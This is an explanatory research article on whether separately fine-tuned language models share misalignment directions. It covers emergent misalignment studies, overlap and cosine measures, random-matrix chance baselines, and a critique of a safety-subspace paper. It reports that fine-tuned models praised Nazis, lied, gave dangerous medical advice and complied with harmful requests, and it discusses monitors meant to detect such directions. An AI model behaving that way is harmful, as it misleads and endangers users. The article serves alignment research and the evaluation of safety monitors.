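# Testing whether separately fine-tuned models share misalignment directions

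## Fine-tuning updates, misalignment directions and measures of overlap

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained language model on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it a skill or a style. It changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and therefore its activations, the signals the model computes as it processes and generates text. Several research groups have fine-tuned copies of one model on different kinds of harmful data and compared the changes. They report that the copies changed in similar directions, which suggests that many kinds of bad behaviour have a common form inside the model. But because the copies start from the same model, their changes would be somewhat similar whatever the data contained. Separating these two sources of similarity requires some linear algebra and a clear baseline for how much similarity to expect by chance.

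### Emergent misalignment

The harmful fine-tunes come from research on emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training models on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code and were not warned about it. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the trained models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

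The original experiment had two controls, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe and reuse in *Conditional misalignment*. One paired the same coding requests with secure code. The educational control kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned. Because the educational control used the same insecure answers, the insecure code alone cannot explain the broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teacher's request gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write insecure code, and that this reason is missing when the vulnerability is unexplained.

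Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained on the educational control data can also give misaligned answers. When they wrapped the test questions in a prompt that resembled this data, GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. With GPT-4o, the educational models reached only 0.3%. A study that treats the educational fine-tune as harmless and subtracts it to remove the effect of insecure code may therefore also remove some of the misalignment.

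Rates like these also depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on the eight questions Betley and colleagues selected, but 6% on the 48 they preregistered.

Most of the work on what happens inside such models uses other data. Turner and colleagues (2025) built datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. A model fine-tuned on one of them is called an organism, a term borrowed from biology for a model that researchers misalign on purpose to study it. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues explain that they had GPT-4o write harmless questions on many subtopics, then a subtly wrong answer and a correct answer to each. The correct answers are also useful, because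 a model trained on them has seen the same prompts without the harmful answers.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, reproduced the effect by training new versions of all three organisms on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. On 168 prompts outside the training domains, the medical organism gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial organism 34.5% and the sports organism 27.3%. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that all three datasets consist of people asking for advice, unlike the insecure-code data. The three organisms therefore have a reason to resemble each other besides the harmful content of their training data.

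### Weight updates and activations

A language model is a stack of layers, and much of the computation in a layer consists of multiplying a vector x (a list of numbers) by a weight matrix W (a grid of numbers) to get another vector, Wx. Fine-tuning changes the starting matrix W₀ to W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW is the weight update. Even a small model has many such updates. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) measured 168 updates in a model with half a billion parameters and reported averages over them.

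Full fine-tuning lets every entry of ΔW vary. Many model organisms are instead trained with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* to reduce the computing resources needed for training. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, whose product is the update, ΔW = BA. For a square matrix with 5,120 rows, a rank of r = 32 reduces the number of trainable values from 26 million to about 328,000. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so ΔW is initially zero and training begins from the original model. A LoRA update can use at most r directions, regardless of the training data.

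The layers pass information along the residual stream, which Soligo and colleagues describe as a linear path of constant width through the model. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the stream is 5,120 numbers wide. Attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately, both read from the stream and write to it.

Many concepts correspond to directions in this space, and researchers look for one that carries misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir took 50 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. They recorded the residual stream at a given layer, averaged it over the tokens (word pieces) of each answer, and then averaged the differences:

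v = (1/50) Σᵢ (hᵢ for the misaligned answer − hᵢ for the aligned answer)

Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector v̂. A researcher can steer a model by adding a multiple of v̂ to the stream, or ablate the direction by replacing each activation h with h − (h·v̂)v̂. This replacement removes the part of h that lies along v̂. Haseeb and Tahir caution that their vector may also reflect differences in content or style between the two sets of answers.

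"Misalignment direction" can therefore mean a direction in activation space, like v̂, or a direction in weight space, which comes from ΔW.

### Subspace overlap and signed cosine

To find the directions in an update, researchers use the singular value decomposition. It splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

The q's are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the p's are the same in the output space, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the strength of each piece. Each piece takes the part of the input along its q, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result along its p. The k strongest output directions span a k-dimensional subspace that summarises where most of the update's output lies.

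Two lines through the origin make one angle. Two k-dimensional subspaces make k of them, the principal angles. Pick a unit vector from each subspace so that the pair lies as close together as possible, and record the angle θ₁ between them; then repeat, each time using only vectors perpendicular to the ones already picked. There is a quick way to compute all this. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace, and let the columns of V do the same for the second. The cosines of the principal angles are then the singular values of UᵀV, and the subspace overlap is the average of their squares:

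overlap = ‖UᵀV‖²_F / k = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

Here ‖·‖²_F is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The overlap ranges from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to 1, when they coincide. Hu and colleagues used this measure to compare LoRA runs, and Altaf used it on full fine-tunes with k = 16. Because the overlap is an average, different arrangements can give the same value. For two planes, an overlap of 0.5 could mean that they share one direction and their remaining directions are perpendicular, or that their directions form two matched pairs, each 45° apart.

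The signed cosine ignores subspaces and treats each update as one long vector:

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ / (‖ΔW₁‖_F ‖ΔW₂‖_F)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The result runs from −1 to 1.

The two measures can disagree completely, even in two dimensions. Let ΔW₁ have the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), and let ΔW₂ be its negative. Each has a single piece, of strength 5. ΔW₁ writes along (0.6, 0.8) and ΔW₂ along (−0.6, −0.8), which is the same line. With k = 1, UᵀV is −0.36 − 0.64 = −1, and squaring it gives an overlap of 1. The signed cosine is (3 × −3 + 4 × −4) / (5 × 5) = −1. Given the input (1, 0), the first update adds (3, 4) to the output and the second subtracts it. If (0.6, 0.8) were the direction of misaligned behaviour, the first fine-tune would make the model more misaligned and the second less, even though their overlap is 1.

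Overlap on the output side also ignores which inputs an update responds to. Let ΔW₃ have the rows (0, 3) and (0, 4). Its output lies along the same line as that of ΔW₁, so their overlap is 1. But ΔW₃ responds to the second input coordinate and ΔW₁ to the first, so their signed cosine is 0.

Altaf found the sign problem in a real model. One fine-tune used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the answer people preferred in each pair. A control used the same pairs but with the labels swapped in a random half, which left no net preference to learn. The real update's overlap was 0.27 with the control and 0.28 with a second real run, which used a new random seed and a new data sample. The signed cosines were further apart, at 0.040 with the control and 0.084 with the second run, even though the control used all of the first run's pairs and the second run used only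 16% of them. Altaf had only one such control on one model, so the exact gap deserves little weight.

### Weights, activations and behaviour

Researchers who say that two models share misalignment may mean that the models' weight updates use the same directions, that their activations shift the same way, or that one intervention changes the behaviour of both. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

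Two models' weight updates can overlap without their activation changes overlapping, and vice versa. An update's effect depends on its input, so two updates can write along the same line and still move the activations differently. On the input (1, 0), for example, ΔW₁ adds (3, 4) and ΔW₃ adds nothing. Every layer also writes to the same residual stream, so a change in layer 10 of one model and a change in layer 20 of another can push later activations the same way, even though the two models have no altered matrix in common.

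A shift in activations that the models share might track the tone of their answers without affecting how harmful those answers are. Testing whether the shift has an effect requires removing or adding the direction, scoring the model's answers, and comparing the scores with those obtained using a random direction of the same size.

Nadaf's experiments show that a result about activations may not hold for weight gradients. Removing a certain subspace from the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Applying the same projection to the weight gradient, the signal that tells the training procedure how to change the weights, made no difference. Even a successful intervention doesn't establish what else the direction does. Removing the subspace from the activations prevented broad misalignment, but it also abolished the narrow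 behaviour that the training data taught.

### What "more than chance" means

A null hypothesis is the default explanation that researchers must reject before they claim a finding. Here, it is that two fine-tunes have nothing in common that bears on misalignment. To test it, researchers need a null model, which specifies how much overlap would appear if the null hypothesis were true. They calculate the range of overlaps the null model produces and check whether the observed overlap falls outside it.

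An overlap figure means little without such an account. Two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always meet in a line, so their overlap is at least 0.5. In 5,120 dimensions, two random planes have an overlap near zero, so 0.5 would be far above chance.

Choosing what structure a random baseline should preserve is harder than fixing its number of dimensions. An isotropic null treats every direction as equally likely. Real fine-tunes easily exceed the overlap it predicts because they share starting weights and a training procedure; in Altaf's experiments, even fine-tunes on unrelated data did so. A structured null keeps some of this known unevenness among directions, so it can be used to test whether fine-tunes overlap more than that unevenness would explain.

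A matched benign control is an even stricter baseline. It is a second fine-tune with the same model, recipe and prompts but harmless answers, such as the correct half of the medical data. If a bad-medicine fine-tune overlaps by 0.2 with both a bad-finance fine-tune and a good-finance one, the 0.2 is not evidence of shared misalignment, even if random subspaces would rarely overlap that much. The seed-to-seed overlap, between two runs of one recipe with different random seeds, provides an upper reference. If two runs on the same harmful data overlap by only 0.3, then an overlap of 0.2 between runs on different datasets is a large share of the most one could expect.

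Whether a finding is useful in practice depends on the choice of null. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model might want a monitor that detects a known misalignment direction, or a repair that removes it. Its engineers would build either tool from a few model organisms, then use it on fine-tunes that nobody has examined. If the shared direction comes from fine-tuning in general, the monitor will flag harmless fine-tunes and the repair will damage what customers trained the model to do. If it comes from one kind of data, such as advice, the monitor will miss misalignment caused by other kinds.

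Misalignment directions transfer between some fine-tuned models but not others. Soligo and colleagues report cosines above 0.8 between the activation directions of different misaligned models, and a single vector that realigned models fine-tuned on different datasets. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice, and 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but ablating a direction from an insecure-code fine-tune of the same base model raised it to 15.28%. The medical direction had an average cosine of +0.77 with the financial direction and −0.04 with the insecure-code direction, so a test limited to advice datasets would have missed this failure.

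## Overlap expected from random subspaces and random matrices

The predictions of the isotropic null depend only on the sizes of the subspaces and matrices, so a reader can compute them for a published overlap without access to the models. An overlap that exceeds them is only weak evidence about misalignment. Chance is enough to explain an overlap that doesn't exceed them, and this includes some overlaps that look large.

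### The average overlap of two random subspaces

Take a fixed k-dimensional subspace of R^d, the space of vectors with d entries, and a random unit vector v. The squared entries of v add up to 1 and no entry has an advantage over another, so each is 1/d on average. Now rotate the coordinates so that the fixed subspace lies along the first k axes. The squared length of the part of v inside the subspace is the sum of k squared entries, which is k/d on average. A random k-dimensional subspace has k perpendicular unit vectors, and each adds k/d on average to ‖UᵀV‖²_F, for a total of k²/d. Dividing by k gives

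expected overlap = k/d

Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a space with 896 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Qwen2.5-0.5B, have an expected overlap of 0.018. When k is much smaller than d, the standard deviation of the overlap is about √2/d, or 0.0016 here. An overlap of 0.025 in a single matrix would therefore be more than four standard deviations above chance.

The two subspaces may also differ in size. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, keep as many of each update's top directions as it takes to hold a set share of its energy, meaning its squared Frobenius norm. They then divide ‖UᵀV‖²_F by the smaller of the two counts. The same argument as before gives an expected total of k₁k₂/d, so the expected overlap is

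max(k₁, k₂)/d

The dimension of the larger subspace determines the overlap expected by chance. In R^1000, a random 10-dimensional subspace and a random 200-dimensional one overlap by 0.2 on average, while two random 10-dimensional subspaces overlap by only 0.01.

Choosing directions by energy can make this baseline very high, because fine-tuning updates have many weak directions. Altaf found that in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, holding 90% of an update's energy took 54% of the available directions on average. If two 896 × 896 updates both need that share, each subspace has 485 dimensions and the overlap expected by chance is 0.54. Since 485 + 485 exceeds 896 by 74, the subspaces must share at least 74 dimensions, whatever the training data.

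Setting k = 1 gives the null for single vectors. The squared cosine of two random vectors in D dimensions is 1/D on average. Positive and negative cosines are equally likely, so the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√D. This standard deviation is 0.014 for activation directions in a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions and 0.0003 for two weight updates with ten million entries each.

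Low rank does not widen this range, because the signed cosine is computed over all the entries of ΔW, no matter how few parameters LoRA trains. If two rank-32 updates to a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix have independent random input and output directions, their cosine still has a standard deviation of 1/5,120, or about 0.0002.

### The closest pair of directions

An average overlap of 0.018 corresponds to a typical angle of about 82 degrees. The smallest principal angle is considerably smaller because it comes from the best match between any combination of the 16 directions in one subspace and any combination of the 16 in the other. For two random 16-dimensional subspaces of R^896, UᵀV is a 16 × 16 matrix of nearly independent entries with a standard deviation of 0.033, and the cosine of the smallest angle is the largest singular value of this matrix.

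Johnstone (2008), in *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles*, gives the distribution of the largest squared cosine. The squared cosines between two random subspaces follow what random matrix theory calls the Jacobi ensemble, and in high dimensions they fill an interval with a sharp upper edge. Let α₁ and α₂ be the angles whose squared sines are k₁/d and k₂/d. The upper edge is then sin²(α₁ + α₂). For subspaces of equal size, with x = k/d, this becomes

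sin²(2α) = 4 sin²α cos²α = 4x(1 − x)

When x is small, the closest pair therefore has a squared cosine about four times the average. For k = 16 and d = 896, the edge is 0.070, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.26 and an angle of about 75 degrees.

Johnstone also gives corrections for finite sizes. With these corrections, the median of the largest squared cosine for these numbers is about 0.060, and one random pair in twenty exceeds 0.075. In a model with 168 matrices of this shape, about eight would exceed 0.075 by chance. A researcher who searches a model for its most similar matrix must also allow for this second search.

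Chance overlap is much greater between larger subspaces. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, simulated 500 observations of 100 random variables and of 150 others that were independent of them. Canonical correlation analysis finds the combinations of variables in each group that correlate best. Its correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between a 100-dimensional and a 150-dimensional subspace of R^500. Although the true correlations were all zero, Johnstone's formula puts the upper edge of the squared cosines at 0.75, an angle of 30 degrees, and their average is 0.3. Bykhovskaya and Gorin warn that in high dimensions, sizeable sample correlations do not show that two datasets are related.

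The edge reaches 1 when k₁ + k₂ reaches d, as *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) notes for the same distribution. Beyond that point the subspaces must intersect, so a smallest angle of zero is uninformative.

### Averages over matrices of different shapes

Altaf's overlaps for Qwen2.5-0.5B are averages over weight matrices of several shapes. They are between output directions, with k = 16, so d is the number of rows in each matrix. Each layer has seven matrices, four in attention (query, key, value and output) and three in the MLP (gate, up and down).

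| Matrices | Rows | Expected overlap | Upper edge of squared cosine | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, value | 128 | 0.125 | 0.44 | 49° |
| Query, output, down | 896 | 0.018 | 0.070 | 75° |
| Gate, up | 4,864 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 83° |

The average expected overlap over the seven matrices is (2 × 0.125 + 3 × 0.0179 + 2 × 0.0033)/7 = 0.044, close to the 0.04 that Altaf measured between a real update and random subspaces. A reader who assumed a dimension of 896 for all seven would expect 0.018 and could mistake a chance overlap for one more than twice the chance level.

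The key and value matrices supply 81% of this average, although each has only 115,000 entries, against 4.4 million for a gate or up matrix. The average therefore depends mostly on overlap in the smallest matrices and very little on overlap in the largest. If the overlap doubled in the key and value matrices and stayed at chance elsewhere, the average would rise from 0.044 to 0.080. If instead the overlap rose to ten times chance in the gate and up matrices alone, the average would reach only 0.053.

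The overlap expected by chance also depends on which side of the matrix is compared. On the input side, six of the seven matrices have 896 dimensions and the down matrix has 4,864, so the expected average is 0.016. If updates had equal amounts of real sharing on both sides, their raw overlap would therefore be lower on the input side.

Subtracting each matrix's expected overlap before averaging is safer. Dividing the excess by its maximum, 1 − k/d, puts matrices of all shapes on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for identical subspaces. This rescaling does not determine how much weight a small matrix should get, so a study should also report results for each matrix type.

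### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The overlap calculations take the top directions of each update as given. Testing whether an update has any directions that stand out from noise requires a separate null model.

Let X be a matrix with n rows and p columns of independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1. Assume p ≤ n and write γ = p/n. The eigenvalues of XᵀX/n are the squared singular values of X divided by n. Every direction has the same true variance, 1, so one might expect all the eigenvalues to be close to 1. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, they instead spread out as the matrix grows. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, state the limiting density:

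f(λ) = √((λ − a)(b − λ)) / (2πγλ), for λ between a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)²

With ten times as many rows as columns, the eigenvalues run from 0.47 to 1.73. For a square matrix they run from 0 to 4, so the strongest direction has four times the average energy even though the matrix has no structure. In a square matrix with 896 rows, the largest eigenvalue varies around 4 on a scale of about 0.03, less than 1% of its value.

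The edge gives the stable rank of noise. An m × n matrix of unit-variance noise has a squared Frobenius norm of about mn, and its largest squared singular value is about (√m + √n)². Dividing one by the other gives

stable rank = mn/(√m + √n)²

This is a quarter of full rank for a square matrix, so a stable rank of 25% is what noise produces and is not evidence that training concentrated the update in a few directions. Altaf checked the formula on the difference between two random initialisations of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The formula predicts 0.250 of full rank for the square matrices, 0.527 for key and value, and 0.490 for the MLP matrices. The measured values were 0.25, 0.54 and 0.49.

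Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the average squared eigenvalue of noise is 1 + γ, so its participation ratio is mn/(m + n), or half of full rank for a square matrix. Averaged over the seven matrix types in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the formula gives 0.755 of full rank, and Altaf measured 0.754. Two standard measures of "effective dimension" therefore give 25% and 50% of full rank for the same square noise matrix, so a measured value of either is hard to interpret without the value of the same measure on noise.

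### Parallel analysis

Psychologists faced this problem in factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors, such as general ability, that explain the correlations among many test scores. They had to decide how many factors were real. In 1965 John Horn proposed parallel analysis, which simulates data with the same size and variances but no correlations, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding one from the simulations. Dobriban and Owen note that Horn knew that noise inflates the largest eigenvalue, two years before Marchenko and Pastur described the effect mathematically.

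Horn compared each eigenvalue with the average of the simulated ones. Later users mostly adopted a stricter standard, such as the 95th percentile. A popular version from 1992 replaces the simulations with shuffling the entries within each column of the data separately, which breaks the links between columns but preserves the values in each. The procedure tests the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and stops at the first one that noise could explain.

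*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies factor analysis to the benchmark scores of AI models. In a set of six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. An older rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, would have kept this second factor. Parallel analysis rejects it because the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalue in 10,000 shuffled versions of the data was 1.92.

To apply the method to fine-tuning, a study would flatten each update into a column of numbers, shuffle each column separately, and compare the eigenvalues before and after. Shuffling removes any tendency of two updates to change the same weights in the same direction, but it also removes any tendency to make large changes to the same weights, regardless of direction. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish one tendency from the other.

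Parallel analysis can also miss weaker factors when one factor is very strong, because shuffling spreads the strong factor's variance over the simulated noise and raises the threshold for all the others. Dobriban and Owen call this shadowing. They counter it by estimating the strong factor, subtracting it from the data and testing the remainder. A direction common to all fine-tuning could shadow a weaker direction that only harmful fine-tunes share, so a study that found one strong common direction would have to remove it before concluding that there were no others.

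### When a shared direction stands out from noise

Suppose two updates really do share something. One subspace contains a vector u and the other a vector v with a true squared cosine of ρ², while all other directions are random. For two subspaces of equal size, the condition that Bykhovskaya and Gorin give for this pair to be visible reduces to

ρ² > k/(d − k)

With k = 16 and d = 896, the threshold is 0.018. If the true squared cosine is below this, the largest observed squared cosine stays at the noise edge of 0.070, as it would for unrelated updates. Above the threshold, the observed value rises past the noise edge but overestimates the true one, because the search for the closest pair also picks up chance alignment from the noise. A true squared cosine of 0.05 is observed as 0.09, and one of 0.10 as 0.13. A reported smallest angle therefore exaggerates the similarity even when the similarity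 is real, although Bykhovskaya and Gorin's formulas can be used to correct for this.

If two subspaces share one direction exactly and the other 15 are random, the average overlap rises from 0.018 to 0.078. It could rise by the same amount if all 16 pairs of directions were slightly closer than chance. The largest cosine distinguishes these cases because it equals 1 only if the subspaces have a direction in common. Anyone who claims that fine-tunes share a misalignment direction should report both the average overlap and the largest cosine.

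With more than two fine-tunes, researchers can look for a direction common to all the updates. They scale N updates of D entries each to length 1 and compute the N × N Gram matrix of pairwise cosines. If the updates are independent noise, the matrix's eigenvalues lie between (1 − √(N/D))² and (1 + √(N/D))² under the Marchenko–Pastur law. If every pair has the same positive true cosine, one eigenvalue is larger than the rest, and its eigenvector weights all the updates equally.

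Whether it rises far enough to be visible depends on a threshold that probabilists call the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Below it, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the noise and carries no trace of the common direction. For the Gram matrix, the direction becomes visible when

c > 1/√(ND)

More updates and larger updates both lower the threshold. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which one dimension of the data is negligible compared with the other. In this limit the threshold falls to zero, and any common direction of fixed strength separates from the noise. A few fine-tunes with millions of weights each come very close to this limit.

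### Why weight updates almost always exceed the isotropic null

For ten updates with ten million entries each, N/D is one in a million, so under the isotropic null the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix lie between 0.998 and 1.002. The threshold for a common cosine c is 0.0001. At c = 0.0002, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.0023, just outside the null range.

That margin is thin with only ten updates, but averaging the cosines over all 45 pairs gives a more sensitive test. Each pairwise cosine has a standard deviation of 0.0003 under the null, so their average has a standard deviation of about 0.00005. A common cosine of 0.0002 is four times that. A test against the isotropic null would therefore reject independence with great confidence, even though 99.98% of each update's squared length would be unrelated to the other updates.

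Almost anything the runs share could account for the remaining 0.02%. They start from the same weights, and they may use the same optimizer and example format. If any of these gave every update a cosine of just 0.014 with one direction, the test would detect a common direction. The range of cosines expected by chance shrinks as 1/√D, so the null hypothesis is even easier to reject in larger models, and a tiny p-value mostly reflects how many weights a model has.

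Detecting that a common direction exists is also much easier than finding out what it is. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) gives the squared cosine between the true direction and the one estimated from the data:

(1 − γσ⁴/β²) / (1 + γσ²/β)

Here β is the variance along the common direction, σ² is the noise variance of each entry, and γ is the number of entries divided by the number of updates. In the example, β = 0.0002, σ² is one ten-millionth and γ is one million, which gives a squared cosine of 0.0015. The test would correctly detect that the ten updates have something in common, but the direction it returned would be almost pure noise, about 88 degrees from the true one. A monitor or repair built on that direction would be useless. For the estimate to reach a squared cosine of 0.5, the updates would need a common cosine of about 0.09, about 450 times the level at which sharing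 became detectable.

The isotropic null also assumes that an update's energy is spread evenly over all its entries, which may not be true of real updates. If updates had ten million entries but all concentrated their energy in the same 1% of them, with independent signs, their cosines would behave like those of vectors with 100,000 entries. The standard deviation would then be about 0.003 instead of 0.0003. A cosine of 0.003 would be about ten standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null, but only about one under a structured null that preserved this concentration.

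Altaf found that the difference between two models' weights can exceed the noise baseline even when neither model was fine-tuned from the other. The released instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, does not descend from the main released version of its base model. The cosine between the two sets of weights was 0.00, so the models did not share a random initialisation and their difference was not a fine-tuning update. Yet the stable rank of that difference was 4.4 times lower than that of noise, almost the same ratio as Altaf computed for the real update after finding the true parent. Altaf concludes that exceeding the noise baseline is necessary but not sufficient, and that the real test is a comparison with fine-tunes on other data.

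## Harmful, useful and safety updates compared in five models

Many defences assume that safety training occupies its own small set of directions in weight space. If it did, engineers could protect those directions while customers fine-tuned a model, or restore them afterwards. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), for example, builds a low-rank projection matrix from a model's safety information and uses it to realign fine-tuned models. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing fine-tuning on harmful data with fine-tuning on harmless data, and found no subspace specific to safety. They studied compliance with harmful requests rather than emergent misalignment, but claims about shared misalignment directions face the same measurement problems.

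### The models and their updates

The five models are Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B. Each has a base version, which only continues text, and an aligned version, which the developer trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The alignment update is the aligned weights minus the base weights.

Ponkshe and colleagues then fully fine-tuned each aligned model in two ways. The useful update came from training on 20,000 maths problems from the MetaMathQA dataset, and the harmful update from training on 4,000 unsafe question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. Each run made one pass through its data with 32 examples per step, or 625 steps for the maths data and 125 for the harmful data.

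A developer's alignment update reflects more than safety training, since the model also learns other things, such as following instructions. For the two Llama models, Ponkshe and colleagues also made their own safety updates by safety-tuning the base models. These updates had a weak effect. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The base Llama 2 7B averaged 4.27, the safety-tuned version 3.54 and the developer's aligned version 1.74.

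### Mode Subspace Overlap

Ponkshe and colleagues compare updates using Mode Subspace Overlap (MSO), the overlap between the subspaces spanned by the output directions that hold a chosen share of each update's energy. They vary that share and plot each overlap beside the value expected for random subspaces. Every pair of updates exceeded that value. In the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. In the safety-tuned models, the useful and safety updates did. The overlap between the alignment and harmful updates was not the largest at any layer of any model. The paper reports the overlaps only as plotted curves, so the ranking is easier to assess than the size of the gaps.

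Ponkshe and colleagues argue that alignment and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so a safety subspace should appear as overlap between the two updates. Because the harmful update overlapped more with the maths update than with the alignment update, they attribute the shared directions to learning in general.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

They compared the harmful update with the negative of the alignment update, which would return the model to its unaligned base. But MSO ignores sign, so it would give the same value whether harmful fine-tuning reversed the alignment update or reinforced it. A signed cosine can distinguish the two cases, as it did for Altaf's preference-trained models.

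A high energy threshold also raises the overlap expected by chance, by different amounts for different pairs. Suppose that in a space of 1,000 dimensions the useful update needs 400 directions, the harmful update 300 and the alignment update 100. The overlap expected by chance would be 0.4 between the useful and harmful updates and 0.3 between the harmful and alignment updates. Unrelated updates of these sizes would therefore produce the published ranking, so a fair ranking must first subtract the overlap expected by chance for each pair.

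The useful and harmful updates also share a starting point and a training recipe, while the alignment update starts from the base model and comes from a company that used a different procedure. Some of the extra overlap between the useful and harmful updates may therefore come from how Ponkshe and colleagues trained them. The results from the safety-tuned models fit this explanation, because they made the safety update with their own training settings and it overlapped most with the useful update. They got similar results when they safety-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with DPO instead, so the finding does not depend on one method of safety training.

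MetaMathQA and BeaverTails differ in subject, style and length of training as well as in harmfulness. These differences make the overlap between the two updates more impressive, since little in the data would explain it. They also make it hard to tell whether the part of the harmful update not shared with the maths update reflects harmful content or just the difference between conversation and maths. BeaverTails also labels harmless pairs, which could have served as a closer control.

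### Keeping or removing the alignment directions

Overlap does not measure behaviour, so Ponkshe and colleagues also tested how the alignment directions affect it. In the Top-K method, they kept only the part of a useful or harmful update that lies in the span of the alignment update's k strongest output directions, and added this part to the aligned model. Random-K instead uses k randomly chosen singular directions of the alignment update, and Random uses the top k directions of a random matrix.

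All three versions kept about the same share of the update's energy, and this share grew in proportion to k. Neither update was noticeably concentrated in the strongest alignment directions. This can be reconciled with the above-chance MSO if the excess is small, because an energy share of 0.27 is hard to distinguish from 0.25 on a plot from 0 to 1.

The effects on behaviour differed more. In Llama 2 7B, harmful fine-tuning raised the harm score from 1.74 to 3.41. With k set to half of the available directions, the score was 2.61 for Top-K, 2.09 for Random-K and 2.15 for Random. Fine-tuning on maths raised accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, from 0.20 to 0.30. With half of the directions, accuracy was 0.26 for Top-K and 0.25 for both controls.

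For each of the five models, the next table shows the percentage of the full fine-tuning effect that remained with half of the directions. These percentages are new calculations from the published scores.

| Model | Maths gain, Top-K | Maths gain, Random-K | Harm increase, Top-K | Harm increase, Random-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
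| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |

Top-K beats Random-K in every model on both measures. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along the strongest alignment directions has a large effect, and that these directions amplify useful and harmful behaviour equally. The table supports the first conclusion but doesn't establish the second. In four of the five models, Top-K's advantage is larger for harm than for maths, and in Llama 2 7B it is 31 percentage points against 10. This is weak evidence of a link to safety, because the maths gains are small and the published scores have only two decimals. In Qwen2.5 7B, a change of 0.01 in accuracy changes the percentage by 14 points. Harm scores and accuracy also need not rise at the same rate.

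Ponkshe and colleagues then asked whether a defender could remove the harmful part of a mixed update. They fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data and removed the alignment directions from the resulting update. They report that harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together, and infer a strict trade-off between safety and usefulness. However, the table captions for this experiment describe keeping the alignment directions instead of removing them, and the scores rise with k, as expected if the directions were kept. Either way, the results show little sign of selectivity. For Llama 2 7B, using half of the directions, Top-K and Random both gave an accuracy of 0.25 and a harm score of 2.15.

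### Overlapping activations

The same measure gave a similar result for activations. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded activations on 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of maths problems and two of harmful prompts. Activations on the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations on the maths set.

A direction could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, because two groups of activations can spread out along the same directions and have different averages. Researchers usually compute a misalignment direction from a difference in averages. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along one direction can control whether a particular model refuses, but they reject the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes only safety.

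### Room for a small safety component

These results are evidence against a dominant linear subspace for safety. If safety made up most of both the alignment update and the harmful update, the two should have overlapped strongly even though they were trained differently, but they did not.

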